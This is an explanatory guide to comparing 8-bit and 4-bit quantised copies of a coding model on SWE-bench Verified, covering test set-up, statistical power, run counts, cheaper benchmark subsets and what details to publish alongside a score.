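To test, for example, whether a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B resolves fewer SWE-bench Verified instances than the 8-bit version, the tester downloads a Q8_0 file and a Q4_K_M file that the same publisher made from the same BF16 original. Files from two publishers could differ in calibration text and chat template as well as in precision. Mehboob and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own 4-bit versions with one conversion tool and equally large text samples.

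The two files take up about 28.7 GB and 16.5 GB. A machine with 48 GB of graphics memory can run either one and still have at least 19 GB for the KV cache.

### The order of work

1. The tester grades the gold patches for all 500 instances several times. If a gold patch fails and the environment can't be repaired, both versions skip that instance.
2. The agent works in fresh containers that have no later commits and no network access.
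3. Both versions get the same releases of the agent program and inference engine, and the same chat template, sampling settings, cache format and context length.
4. The tester limits tokens or steps and sets a clock limit so generous that only stuck runs reach it.
5. The 8-bit version has to come close to a published score.
6. Only then do the runs that count begin, with the two versions taking turns.

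Blocking the network can make some instances impossible to grade. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of agent training, leaves out 17 Verified instances, nine of them because their tests need the internet. Agents had solved all nine in runs with network access, but every offline run timed out. Four of the nine come from Requests, which has only eight instances in Verified. A tester can keep such instances by blocking the network while the agent works, then grading the patch in a separate container with network access.

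mini-SWE-agent is a sensible agent program for this test, because Vals AI has already used it to measure Qwen3.8-27B at 86.0%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, two runs of the same set-up will differ by more than 3.4 points only about one time in twenty. An 8-bit score between 83% and 89% is therefore close enough. A score of 75% would suggest a faulty template, parser or context limit, and the tester should look for the fault by changing one setting at a time. Runs made during this search don't count towards the comparison.

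A published score from a hosted model is a less exact target for comparison. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used open-weight models through two hosting services. They could choose each model by name but had no record of which build each service ran, and the build could have changed during the study. Someone running a downloaded file knows which weights produced the score.

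A time limit of four hours per instance would be more than 20 times the average time that Red Hat measured for this model in OpenCode. Five time-outs can lower a score by a percentage point, so if either version has more than a few, the tester should raise the limit and rerun both.

Alternating between model versions helps keep changes over time from distorting the comparison. If the 8-bit version ran in the first week and the 4-bit version in the second, the effect of a software update in between could be mistaken for an effect of quantisation. Switching versions after every 50 instances spreads the effects of such changes over both.

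### How many runs?

Power is the chance that a test detects a loss that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. If the two versions disagree on a share d of instances, the smallest loss that n paired attempts can detect with 80% power is roughly:

smallest detectable loss = 2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance and the 0.84 needed for power. With 15% disagreement and one run of each version on 500 instances, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √(0.15 ÷ 500), or about 5 points. Detecting a loss of 2 points takes 2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,900 paired attempts, which means six runs of each version on every instance.

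| Versions disagree on | Loss detectable with one run each | Runs of each version to detect 3 points | Runs of each version to detect 2 points | Machine time for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of instances | 2.8 points | 1 | 2 | 15 days |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2 | 4 | 31 days |
| 15% | 4.9 | 3 | 6 | 46 days |
| 22.5% | 5.9 | 4 | 9 | 70 days |

The last column assumes 669 seconds per instance, the average Red Hat measured for the BF16 model in OpenCode. At that speed, one pass through Verified takes about 93 hours if the instances run one after another. The same model took twice as long in Pi, and a home computer may well be slower than Red Hat's. Running several agents at once shortens the test, though four agents won't finish in a quarter of the time. Both versions should run with the same number of agents.

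Disagreement on 15% of tasks is a reasonable starting guess. Two equally good versions would disagree that often if their scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which was the median in a separate set of experiments on Verified that Bjarnason and colleagues cite. Their own median was 1.5 points, which corresponds to 22.5% disagreement. They calculated that detecting a 2-point difference would then take about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 36.

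The true figure could be lower for a model as strong as Qwen3.8-27B. After the first pass, the tester can count the disagreements and adjust the number of runs, ideally without looking at which version is ahead.

The formula also assumes that attempts have independent outcomes. That assumption fails if something affects a whole run, as probably happened in Schwartz's tests of Qwen3.5-2B. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a paired test on two single runs describes only those runs, because it cannot show how much each method varies from run to run. A second pass is a useful check even when one would be enough according to the table.

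A further assumption is that the disagreements come from chance. If a third of them were instances that one version always resolves and the other never does, more runs on those instances would provide no new information about other bugs. For a claim about bugs in general, the smallest loss that six runs of each version could detect would then be about 3.2 points instead of 2.

### A possible result

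Three runs of each version would be a good compromise. They would take about 23 days without running anything in parallel, and the difference between the versions' scores would have a standard error of 1 point. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2.8 points. If the versions were equally good, it would have an 82% chance of showing that they differ by less than 3 points.

Suppose the 8-bit version averages 86.0% and the 4-bit version 83.8%. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.2 to 4.2 points, so the 4-bit version is probably worse. The 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.8 points, so the tester can't claim that the loss is below 3 points.

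Mehboob and colleagues checked their results with a permutation test, which would also work here. For each instance, a program decides at random whether to swap the two versions' results, keeping all the runs of that instance together. It then recalculates the gap, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. If 2% of these shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 2%.

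The tester should choose the final number of runs without knowing the gap between the models' scores. Checking the gap after every run and stopping as soon as it is statistically significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check can produce one.

### Cheaper tests

*SWE-bench Verified Mini* is useful for quickly finding a broken template, but it is too small to distinguish between two good quantised files. It has 50 instances and takes up 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB, according to *SWE-Replay* (2026). One pass would take about nine hours at Red Hat's speed. If two versions disagree on 15% of instances, one run of each could detect only a loss of about 15 points or more. On Princeton's leaderboard for Mini, two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%.

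It also isn't clear how well Mini represents Verified. The leaderboard calls it a random subset, while *SWE-Replay* describes its difficulty and pass rates as close to those of the full set. The first 13 instances that *SWE-Replay* lists are all Django pull requests numbered between 11790 and 12193. Verified also includes Django pull requests 9296 and 14725, so a random draw is unlikely to produce such a narrow range.

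*Pairing Matters* (2026) used a fixed set of 100 Verified instances to compare 18 combinations of model and agent program. Django supplies 33% of this set, compared with 46% of Verified, so smaller projects count for more. The study used a documented random procedure to replace tasks that turned out to have grading faults. This approach is fair for comparing systems within one study, but the scores are not comparable with scores on all 500 instances. A set of 100 instances can detect a loss of about 11 points.

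Statistical models can give more accurate score estimates from a small sample. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) predicted scores on Verified from 20 random instances. The plain score on those instances missed the official score by 8.2 points on average. An item-response model, which takes into account how other systems did on each instance, reduced the error to 4.8 points, and adding information from the trajectories reduced it to 4.3. An error of 4.3 points is small enough to place a new model roughly on the leaderboard, but it is larger than the score loss from most well-made 4-bit files.

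Another way to save time is to skip instances that are too easy or too hard to reveal a difference. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends running only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, although absolute scores became unreliable.

Testing only borderline instances is risky for quantised copies, because quantisation may make a model fail tasks it used to resolve reliably. Suppose the 8-bit version always resolves 375 instances and the 4-bit version fails 4% of them. A test limited to borderline instances would miss this entire loss of 15 instances, or 3 points on Verified. The tester can guard against this by including a random sample of the reliably resolved instances and giving each more weight.

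The selection also has to be based on earlier runs. Dropping the instances that both versions resolved or both failed after the comparison has been run saves no time and exaggerates the gap. If one version alone resolves 40 instances and the other alone resolves 25, the gap is 3 percentage points on all 500 instances but 23 points on the 65 that remain.

Fresh tasks avoid the problem of memorised fixes, but they are often harder, and there are usually fewer of them. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best combination of agent and model resolved 23% of new tasks from SWE-bench's projects and 19% of those from other projects, when leading systems exceeded 60% on Verified. A small local model might score so low on such tasks that a loss would be hard to detect. A comparison on the 57 SWE-rebench tasks from February 2026 could detect a loss of about 14 points or more.

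### Better weights or a better set-up?

The design so far tests which weights are better under equal conditions. A user with one computer may care more about which set-up repairs the most bugs on that machine. For that question, the hardware and the available time stay fixed, and each version uses the settings that suit it best. The 4-bit file leaves 12 GB more memory free than the 8-bit file, which could hold a longer context or a second agent's cache. Running it with the 8-bit version's settings would hide that advantage.

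A score that is poor evidence about a model's weights can still help a user choose what to run on a particular machine. Schwartz's BF16 copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B timed out many times, so its low score is weak evidence about the weights. But if the user would also give up after the same time limit, the score correctly shows that the BF16 copy was a poor choice for that machine. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the realistic alternatives are a 4-bit copy of the 27B model and an 8-bit copy of a smaller one.

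Set-ups need to be tuned on different instances from those used to compare them. If the tester tries ten combinations of context length and temperature on Verified and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. The Full set has about 1,800 instances outside Verified that can be used for tuning, although many of them are faulty.

*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a method for comparing two versions of a set-up without running the whole benchmark. It uses published results to find tasks whose outcome in a single run helps predict the score on the full benchmark. Only 22 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE met Conn's reporting threshold for this. The developer fixes the task set and scoring rules before the first comparison, then runs the current version in the intended agent program to check that its score is not near 0% or 100%.

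Conn used the method to revise a coding agent's instructions, spending $27.86 on 13 evaluations. The adopted version cost 58% less to run than the first, a clear result. It also scored higher (42.4% against 36.5%), but a gap that large could easily be chance (p = 0.33). A small test may therefore be enough to choose the cheaper or faster set-up, even if it can't show which one repairs more bugs.

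A faster model can also make more attempts in the same time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared three runs of one combination of agent and model with three of another, the weaker combination did better 28 to 44% of the time. But keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than making one attempt. Their agents could measure each attempt against a labelled data set, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have.

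### What to publish with the score

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes if any part of the file changes, so it can reveal that a publisher has replaced a file without renaming it.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model file | Publisher, file name and hash |
| Precision | Average bits per weight and the format of the KV cache |
| Software | Versions of the inference engine, agent program, grader and container images |
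| Template | The full chat template and the name of the tool-call parser |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, penalties and reasoning mode |
| Context | Maximum length and what happens when it is full |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, clock time and number of agents running at once |
| Hardware | Graphics card, memory and resources for each container |
| Access | Whether the agent could reach the internet or later commits |
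| Instances | Names of excluded instances and the reasons |
| Errors | Time-outs, crashes, empty patches and context overflows for each version |
| Results | The outcome of every run on every instance, with patches and trajectories |

The last row is the most valuable, because other people can use it to run a paired test, search for copied fixes or regrade the patches with stricter tests, which they can't do with only a total score.

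Leaderboards already cover part of the list. According to SWE-bench's *submit to leaderboard* page, submissions to its Multimodal benchmark should include the patches, a description of the model or method, and a file with details such as whether the system is open source. Princeton's board for Verified Mini shows the cost and number of runs, marks results its team has reproduced, and offers the trajectories for download. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public attempts per task, according to Conn. On the main Verified leaderboard, Johnson and Helm found complete trajectories and per-instance results for 107 of 119 systems.

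In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. Every score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the testers did to guard against leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also give the score on that part. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their private benchmarks.

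Ganhotra's proposal mostly covers the quality of the test rather than how someone ran it, which is the main subject of the list above. Both cover leakage, excluded instances and uncertainty. A home tester can cite the existing audits to describe the known faults of Verified. Publishing the result for each instance would also let anyone recalculate the score without the faulty instances if OpenAI ever names them.
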